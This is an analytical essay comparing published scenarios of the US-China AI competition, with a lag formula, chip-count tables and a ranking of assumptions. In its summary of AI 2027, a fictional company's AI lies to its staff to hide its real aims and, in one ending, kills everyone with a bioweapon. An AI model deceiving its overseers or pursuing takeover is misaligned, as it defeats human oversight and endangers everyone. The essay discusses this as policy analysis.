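In May 2026 Anthropic described two versions of 2028, one in which the United States leads China in AI by one to two years and one in which it leads by only a few months. Other published scenarios end with human extinction, a verified treaty, or Europe dependent on both powers. Their writers disagree about how AI works and want readers to support different policies.

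### A scenario is not a forecast

A forecast attaches a probability to an event. For example, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030 if only technical limits slow progress. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

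A scenario describes one possible course of events, which need not be likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can check whether a policy would work in all of them. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

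The dates in a scenario can differ from its writers' own forecasts by years. In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a personal median of 2030 for that milestone. Showing that one event wouldn't lead to the next, or that the scenario leaves out an obvious alternative, is therefore a stronger objection than showing that its events didn't happen on time.

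### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip licences, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out. The company expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. Which future comes about depends on what US policymakers do in 2026.

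In the wide-lead scenario, the United States tightens its chip export controls, funds their enforcement and deters distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

In the close-race version, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are also cheaper, and China adopts them faster in its economy, army and hacking units. Chinese data centres spread abroad, especially in poorer countries.

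Anthropic starts with compute, arguing that Chinese developers lack enough of their own and stay close through distillation, smuggling and rented chips. It says better models then win more users at home and abroad, although fast adoption can outweigh a small gap in ability. It also argues that if Chinese companies can use American chips at home, Huawei can export its own. This is plausible, since Huawei shelved its foreign sales in 2026 because it couldn't meet Chinese demand.

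Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, says that Chinese developers distil its models, and would benefit from most of what it recommends. Chinese critics also attribute other motives to the company. Fudan University points to Anthropic's 2025 contract with the US Defense Department, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticises the company for not calling for dialogue.

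The bigger problem is that Anthropic pairs the policy it wants with the good outcome and inaction with the bad one. It has no scenario in which China catches up despite tighter controls, or in which Washington relaxes them and Beijing turns the chips away, as it largely did with the H200. Anthropic also describes the bad outcome inconsistently. Its introduction has Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but the scenario leaves them a few months behind, roughly where they were in 2026. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

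OpenAI, which has similar commercial interests, apparently considered more possibilities. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, the company laid out four futures and found that China could win in two. The four futures differ on two variables, one of which is America's relative compute.

### AI 2027 and its authors' second thoughts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about two fictional companies, America's OpenBrain and China's DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, which published the story in April 2025, sells no models but now campaigns for slower development. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

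In mid-2026 in the story, China has 12% of the world's AI compute and is about six months behind. Beijing starts to merge its AI companies' research and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. China still falls further behind because its weaker models are less help with AI research, so in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Theft serves the same purpose here as distillation does in Anthropic's account, but it transfers the whole model at once. DeepCent can then run the model, with about half as much compute as OpenBrain has.

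In this scenario, a gap of a few months matters a lot because AI speeds up its own development. Research goes four times as fast once AI can do all the coding, and 25 times as fast once it outperforms human researchers. At that pace, a three-month lag amounts to more than six years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

AI 2027 has two endings, and the United States is ahead of China in both. The endings diverge after staff at OpenBrain, a fictional US company, find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real aims. In one ending, the company races on, partly for fear of China, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down, and the US government pools the country's AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined project builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee and makes a deal with China's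 weaker superintelligence.

The scenario's writers have checked it against events several times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That was an assessment of their own work, and Naam's check of the forecast for task lengths was far less favourable.

They also have a simpler way to date the automated coder. Kokotajlo guesses that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, that the milestone needs a 20-fold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19:

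time = log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, close to the mid-2028 date in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a date that had earlier been late 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks gave nearly the same answer. But he guessed the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The scenario's predictions about China have been less accurate. By its own later assessment, the six-month gap was about right, but there has been no news of Beijing merging its AI projects, and a merger would probably have become known.

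In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do not act. In the version the group wants, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to *AI 2040*, explains how the delay would work. Inspectors from each country track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI ability. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, to work on safety. The delay can't last indefinitely, because a country could be training a dangerous model on the missing 1.5% of chips, though the group estimates that this would take more than ten years.

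### Futures built on counts of chips and gigawatts

In a CSIS paper, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. In his analysis, China can keep up in the near term by concentrating its chips in one laboratory. By 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips, this will stop working unless China finds a way around export controls.

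Harithas took the position of a Chinese planner and considered China's options. China could hide a large data centre at an aluminium smelter, where nobody would notice the electricity use, and the United States might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. China could also spread training over many sites, look for algorithms that need less compute, or develop new kinds of chip. This is the most useful part of the paper, because in most American scenarios China does little but smuggle and steal.

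Harithas's numbers are now out of date. Harithas expected about 1.9 million of China's chips to be H20s or similar models, but sales of those models then stalled. Harithas also cited a report that Huawei aimed for volume production with its own EUV machines by 2027, a date that now looks several years too early.

Europe 2031 (2026), a scenario from the Arq Foundation in Brussels, runs from January 2025 to March 2031. It is "disciplined imagination, not a prediction", according to its website. It ends with the United States leading in software, China leading in robots, and Washington rationing Europe's compute, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The fear of such rationing is plausible. A day after the scenario was published, the Trump administration blocked "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable model,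 according to Tech Defused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty*.

Europe could change this future. If it decided in 2026 to triple its share of the world's compute by 2031, the American share would fall by about nine percentage points and China's by only 1.5. The paper recommends that Europe do this.

In the forecast behind Europe 2031, annual growth in compute slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mostly because the world can't make EUV machines fast enough. About 700 machines should exist by then. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031, just above the 370 in the forecast. But the slower growth and China's 15% share both follow unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, so Europe 2031 doesn't independently confirm that group's view of the compute race.

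### Futures from critics of the controls

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from mid-2025, describes how a race between the United States and China to build human-level AI could end in war. Both governments come to believe that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Each gives most of its compute to one or two companies, which become targets. Neither side can tell how close the other is, so one of them considers attacking the other's data centres first. Beijing might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for America's leading models. Whether the race takes this path depends on whether the two governments start talking seriously about AI within about two years of the paper's writing.

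The author regularly takes part in international meetings on AI safety and favours relaxing some controls. The essay predicts that the chip shortage will ease as China makes more of its own chips, which hadn't happened by late 2026. Its argument about Taiwan doesn't depend on this prediction and is stronger if the controls work, because China has more reason to act if it is falling behind.

Chinese scholars tend to put open models at the centre of their scenarios. In an interview published by Fudan University, a scholar named Cai accepts that Chinese models trail the best American ones. Cai argues that if Washington steps up its pressure on them, China will stop chasing closed American models and compete through a worldwide network of open ones. That would suit China's strength in downloads. But Alibaba kept the weights of its best model private in November 2026, so Chinese companies may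 not be willing to release the open models this strategy requires.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* explores a related possibility over a much shorter period. In one of its scenarios, Z.ai announces a fictional GLM 6, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos, and puts the weights online within hours. It then matters less for security who leads, because criminals and every government have the model too.

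### The scenarios side by side

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, offers a way to compare all these scenarios. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began. The essay describes eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

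Anthropic and *AI 2027* both assume that AI becomes very powerful and that China is racing. Anthropic's two futures differ mainly in how easy copying is, which it thinks Washington can decide. Sullivan and Feldman partly agree, arguing that chip controls still give the US time if copying is easy because of distillation or theft, but become "essentially useless" if it is easy because China has good chips of its own. None of the scenarios in the table explores a world in which AI progress levels off, although wide adoption would matter most there.

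A dash in the table means that the scenario doesn't turn on that point.

| Scenario | Transformative AI | US and Chinese compute | Enforcement | Distillation | Adoption | Distribution abroad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, wide lead | By 2028 | About 11 to 1 | Strict | Mostly stopped | Fast in democracies | Mostly American | US 12 to 24 months ahead |
| Anthropic, close race | By 2028 | Smaller gap, no figure | Weak | Continues | Faster in China | Cheap Chinese AI spreads | China a few months behind |
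| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2027 | China has 12% of the world's | Smuggling continues | Theft of weights instead | US government and army rely on AI | – | US ahead, but may lose control of its AI |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | 2030, delayed to 2040 | Jointly audited | Mutual inspection | – | Very fast in the 2030s | Open to all countries | Agreed tie |
| CSIS | Uncertain | 14.3 to 4.6 million chips | Leaky at first | – | – | – | China keeps up, then struggles by 2030 |
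| Europe 2031 | Within years | About 4.6 to 1, in gigawatts | – | – | US in software, China in robots | Europe depends on both | Europe loses its say |
| The Cairo Review | Within a few years | Gap shrinks over time | Controls backfire | – | China strong | – | No winner, risk of war |
| Cai, at Fudan University | – | – | US pressure grows | – | – | Open models | Contest moves to open models |

The 11-to-1 ratio is another group's estimate, which Anthropic cites for a world with stronger controls. The ratios can't be compared directly, because one measures chips, another electricity and a third computing power.

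### Is it a race?

Critics of the race framing argue that it can create the danger it describes. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the whole relationship. Anthropic also rejects the word "race", saying the competition has no finish line. But it still tells Washington that the opportunity to secure a lead won't last long, so avoiding the word does little to answer the criticism.

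It's also unclear whether Beijing is committed to the same race. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that Chinese officials worry more about AI's effects on society than American officials do. Beijing's conduct in 2026 gives this some support, since the government kept out most of the H200s it could have had and hasn't merged the country's AI laboratories. Chinese companies are still racing, though, and they rent chips abroad and distill American models to stay near the frontier.

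The two sides also disagree about how closely Chinese AI is tied to the military. The Cairo Review essay describes China's leading AI companies as civilian, with few or no links to the army. Anthropic answers that the army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms. Both could be right, because anyone can use an open-weight model for purposes its developer never planned.

The most serious criticism is that the race prevents cooperation on safety. The Cairo Review essay quotes Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anthropic replies that the danger comes from a narrow gap, which tempts companies on both sides to skip precautions. It adds that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that China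 will negotiate more seriously when it is well behind. *AI 2027* supports the point about narrow gaps, because OpenBrain presses on partly out of fear of a rival only months away. But a wide lead makes AI safer only if American developers, who also compete with each other, use the time to slow down.

Some contact has continued despite the controls. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. The talks have produced shared definitions, which are useful but fall far short of a treaty.

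The Cairo Review essay proposes official talks, a revival of the international safety summits that began in Britain in 2023, and looser controls on chips for inference. *AI 2040* goes much further. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman explains why even good inspections might not be enough. Washington would not accept a deal that gives China time to catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserves the American lead as containment. Supporters of the *AI 2040* plan expect China to agree because it is losing and would welcome a tie. But China's losing position is also the best reason for the United States to refuse, unless American leaders come to fear their own AI more than China's.

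## Which assumptions decide the outcome of the scenarios

Anthropic's optimistic scenario puts the United States 12 to 24 months ahead of China in 2028. The company cites an 11-fold advantage in compute, which the lag formula converts into a lead of 11.6 months. A 24-month lead would require a 144-fold advantage, or a 16-fold advantage if all leaks of American methods ended.

### How leaks compare with chips

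The formula uses the leader's compute advantage (R), the yearly growth factors of compute (p) and algorithms (a), and the delay in years before the follower learns the leader's methods (d):

lag = (ln R + d ln a) ÷ (ln p + ln a)

With p = 4 and a = 3, it gives these leads in months:

| Compute advantage | Methods leak at once | Methods leak after six months | Nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold (new compute since 2022) | 9.5 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
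| 11-fold | 11.6 | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| 16-fold | 13.4 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 144-fold | 24.0 | 26.7 | 43.0 |

If nothing leaks, the follower has to find each method itself, and does so only when it reaches the point where the leader found that method. The delay then equals the lag, and the formula reduces to ln R ÷ ln p.

With an 11-fold compute advantage, stopping every leak of methods and outputs adds nine months to the lead. Doubling the compute advantage adds only 3.3 months, and the advantage would have to grow nearly sevenfold to add nine. Leaks can therefore matter as much as the number of chips.

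No government could stop every leak, though, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals can learn a lot from how a released model behaves. Leaks also seem to be fast at present, since the measured lag of five to seven months is shorter than the formula predicts even when methods leak immediately. If the formula overestimates the lag by as much in 2028, an 11-fold advantage would mean a lead of only six to nine months, which is closer to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario than to its optimistic one.

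Slower progress makes a long lead easier to get. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.1-fold, an 11-fold advantage gives a 17-month lead, and a 24-month lead requires a 28-fold advantage. But Anthropic expects progress to speed up, which would shorten the lead unless American companies kept their methods secret.

### Where the 11-to-1 ratio comes from

Anthropic attributes the ratio to "one study" of what would happen if the United States tightened its restrictions. It doesn't say which year the ratio is for, or whether the ratio compares all chips in use or only new ones. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gives a similar ratio, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, but for April 2026, before any tightening, so it is probably not the study Anthropic meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also puts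 the existing advantage at about tenfold.

Anthropic says Huawei will make 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same figures as in CFR's analysis. CFR got them by assuming that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice CFR's own median estimates. With the median estimates, the figures fall to under 3% and about 1%.

An independent count makes 11 to 1 look plausible. ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese compute it could find and got 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of that was rented abroad and 450,000 smuggled. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same total. The world had about 20 million H100e, and counting all the rest as American (which is too generous) gives these ratios:

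| Chips available to Chinese developers | Ratio | Predicted lead |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.8 million H100e | 6 to 1 | 8.8 months |
| Without rented chips | 10 to 1 | 11.2 months |
| Without rented or smuggled chips | 14 to 1 | 12.8 months |

So perfect enforcement would add about four months to the lead, most of it from ending rentals. (Epoch AI's higher count of smuggled chips would make their share of the gain larger.)

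The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total matters more than that. The predicted lead is 11.2 months if the total is 1.8 million H100e and 5.6 months if it is 4.8 million. This uncertainty is a problem for proposals to fix the ratio by law. Phillips-Robins and Tan would let Nvidia sell chips to China as long as the American advantage stayed around 8 or 9 to 1, while John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants at least 10 to 1. Moving from 8 to 10 changes the predicted lead by about one month. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge the measurement problem, noting that official and private estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed fourfold.

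### Will the controls hold?

Assumptions about chip sales produce the widest range of outcomes. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compared how much compute the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China, or 49 times if developers could make full use of the fast 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newest chips. With unlimited H200 sales to China, it would gain 1.3 to 4 times as much, or 2.1 to 6.7 times with 4-bit arithmetic.

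Each year's production changes the total only gradually. If the American stock of compute grew fourfold a year for two years, and the United States kept adding 21 to 49 times as much compute as China, its overall advantage would rise from 7-fold to between 19-fold and 36-fold. The predicted lead would grow to between 14 and 17 months, so strict chip controls alone could produce a lead in the lower half of Anthropic's range. If the ratios for unlimited sales lasted long enough to apply to the whole stock, the lead would be 8 to 15 months shorter than under a lasting ban.

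The think tank's estimate assumed that Chinese companies would buy as many H200s as they could, because Beijing had not yet restricted purchases, but it then did. This assumption had the largest effect on the lead, and whether it held depended partly on a decision by the Chinese government, which most American scenarios don't treat as a variable.

Estimates of the effect of limited sales depend heavily on how much computing power China is assumed to have without them. The January 2026 rule capped H200 sales at about 890,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that this many chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, and CNAS (2026) estimated that they would equal over twice the expected output of Chinese factories. Epoch AI later estimated Chinese output at 1.1 million H100e, more than the whole quota. Added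 to ChinaTalk's total, the quota would have shortened the predicted lead by only 1.3 months.

Both think tanks doubted that the United States could control what happened to the chips afterwards. IAPS argued that nobody outside China can check where the chips are or who uses them, and CNAS called the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

The United States can restrict rented chips more easily because they are outside China. But a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) suggests that leaving cloud access open may have been useful because it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing and keep the threat of cutting them off in reserve. The analysis also notes that selling chips to a company in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The November 2026 rule appears to leave this gap open.

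### One laboratory or the whole country

The result changes a great deal if one laboratory's chips matter more than national totals, as CSIS believes. At the growth rates above, a Chinese laboratory with 100,000 H100e would be nearly 14 months behind OpenAI. If Beijing gave that laboratory 40% of the chips inside China, or about 700,000 H100e, it would be about four months behind, even if China's total stayed the same.

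If Beijing pooled China's chips, as it does in *AI 2027*, the other Chinese developers would lose much of their capacity to serve customers. The chips also come from Nvidia, Huawei and smaller makers and are spread over many sites, so a laboratory could not easily use them for one training run. Washington could respond by pooling American chips, of which there are far more.

### Does a lead grow by itself?

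Anthropic writes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". But if methods leak after six months, faster progress in algorithms shortens the lead in time while widening the gap in ability. The wider gap could still be decisive for security, because the harm a hacking model can do depends on how much better it is than its victims' defences, not on how many months it took to build.

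The American lead shows no sign of compounding so far, since China's measured lag in mid-2026 was shorter than its average since 2023. The lead has not simply decayed either. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but China did not. This history is a weak guide to the future because AI agents began to do a large share of research tasks only in 2026.

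### Before 2028 or after 2030

Forecasters disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put his median estimate for full automation at 2040.

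ChinAI points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive was predicting such systems for 2026 or 2027, while the company's 2026 paper gives 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called the company's earlier prediction very unlikely to come true, but considered them plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

If the early dates are right, the United States is in a strong position. The factories, memory lines and export rules that exist now favour it, and they will matter more than the chips in use at the end of 2026. At threefold growth a year, those chips will be only a ninth of the total two years later. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that electricity shouldn't be a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028, since America can probably find enough for its chips.

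The same article accepts that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s. AI Futures Project argues that strict enforcement of export controls, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. CSIS takes nearly the opposite view of the timing, concluding that China can keep up for now but will struggle by 2030, when one frontier model may need millions of chips.

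The disagreement is about whether China's chip production will grow faster than a frontier developer's needs. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output, which supports CSIS's view of the national gap. But Huawei's output would still be enough to give one Chinese laboratory millions of chips, which is the test CSIS uses. There is very little evidence about the period after 2030, when China may have EUV machines and stacked chips.

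Electricity also matters more over a longer period. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A year's delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If half of America's chips sat waiting for power, its predicted lead would shrink by 3.3 months.

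Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) starts from the 2030s. It argues that China's protected home market gives its companies the sales to cut costs and pay for research, while its factories give it capacity that no Western country can match alone. The United States would then need to pool demand and production with its allies, so controls that alienate them would do more harm. ChinAI similarly argues that if AI takes a decade to have its full effect, the benefits of chip controls fade while the drawback of having pushed China to build its own supply chain grows.

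### Does the best model win the market?

Anthropic calls model capability a main driver of adoption and worldwide distribution. Revenue supports this claim, because customers spend far more on the best American models than on Chinese ones, but download counts do not, because Chinese developers lead there with open-weight models that are cheaper and slightly weaker. Customers can also use models from both countries. ChinAI gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI company that offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

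Anthropic also fears that China would adopt a nearly equal model faster than the United States would. Jeffrey Ding answers in ChinAI that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. Ding also doubts that armies can deploy new AI abilities in weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, three engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand needed time to adapt, and for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work.

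Governments can also override the market. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. If Washington can withdraw the best model overnight, foreign customers are safer with a slightly weaker one on their own servers.

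RAND suggests that a compute advantage could also let the United States lead in AI use, even if Chinese models catch up in capability, because more chips can serve more users and run more agents.

### Events that most scenarios leave out

**A supply shock in Taiwan.** People have long thought that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking is a "silicon shield" that discourages a Chinese attack. Lawfare notes that export controls could weaken this shield by leaving China with less to lose. Epoch AI finds China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply. It modelled a Taiwan shock and a break in trade, following chips through both economies with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

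That result is about whole economies, including the factories that put chips into cars and phones. A shock that hurt China's economy more could still narrow the American lead in AI, because American AI depends on new chips from Taiwan while Huawei now relies mainly on Chinese factories. If Taiwan's production had stopped for all of 2026, and nobody had replaced it, the United States would have kept about 17 million H100e while China added 1.1 million. The American advantage would have fallen from about 6-fold to 4.4-fold, and the predicted lead from 8.8 months to 7.2.

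**Theft of model weights.** Among the scenarios compared earlier, only *AI 2027* gives theft a central role. A thief who copied the leader's newest model would catch up at once but fall behind again as the leader improved. A single theft would therefore help for no longer than the thief's usual lag behind the leader, unless the stolen model sped up the thief's own research. Repeated thefts could keep the gap small indefinitely. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, so export controls would limit the benefit.

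**A voluntary slowdown.** A pause shortens the leader's lead by about a month for every month it lasts, if the follower keeps its pace. A six-month pause in mid-2026 would have erased the whole public lead. The loss might have been smaller, because Chinese developers would have had no new American models to distil and fewer methods to copy. ChinAI questions Anthropic's view that a wide lead makes AI safer, citing a model of AI races in which extra competitors raise the danger when ability is low but can reduce it when ability is high.

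Apart from *AI 2040*, few scenarios treat **an agreement between the United States and China** as a serious possibility. If both countries stopped at the same level of AI ability, the lead would matter mainly if the deal collapsed, when the country with more chips and better unpublished methods would have a head start. ChinAI argues that tighter chip controls make cooperation harder, especially if a treaty relied on checks built into the chips.

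### The assumptions ranked

The table ranks the assumptions by how much they change the predicted lead. Most of the assumptions with the largest effects have the weakest evidence, because they depend on what governments decide.

| Change | Effect on the American lead | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited H200 sales for years, instead of a lasting ban | 8 to 15 months shorter | Weak: Beijing refused most of the chips |
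| Beijing gives one laboratory 700,000 H100e, not 100,000 | About 10 months shorter | Weak: no sign of it so far |
| No methods leak, instead of all leaking at once | 9 months longer | Weak: leaks seem fast, but nobody has measured them |
| China steals the newest US model | Gone, then regrows | Weak: no case to measure |
| Compute and algorithms grow more slowly | 6 months longer | Fairly strong for past growth rates, weak for future ones |
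| US developers pause for six months | Up to 6 months shorter | Weak: depends on how China responds |
| China has 4.8 million H100e, not 1.8 million | 5.6 months shorter | Moderate: two methods agree on about 2.8 million |
| Perfect enforcement against rentals and smuggling | 4 months longer | Moderate for the number of chips, weak for enforcement |
| Half of US chips lack power | 3.3 months shorter | Weak: shortages are likely, but not on this scale |
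| Taiwan makes no chips for a year | 1.6 months shorter | Weak: a rough calculation |

The table has no row for the date of transformative AI because the formula doesn't include it, but that date determines which rows matter. Before 2028, China could pool its chips or steal a model, but it could not build a chip industry to match America's. With another decade, it might, and today's ratio of chips would be a poor guide to who leads.
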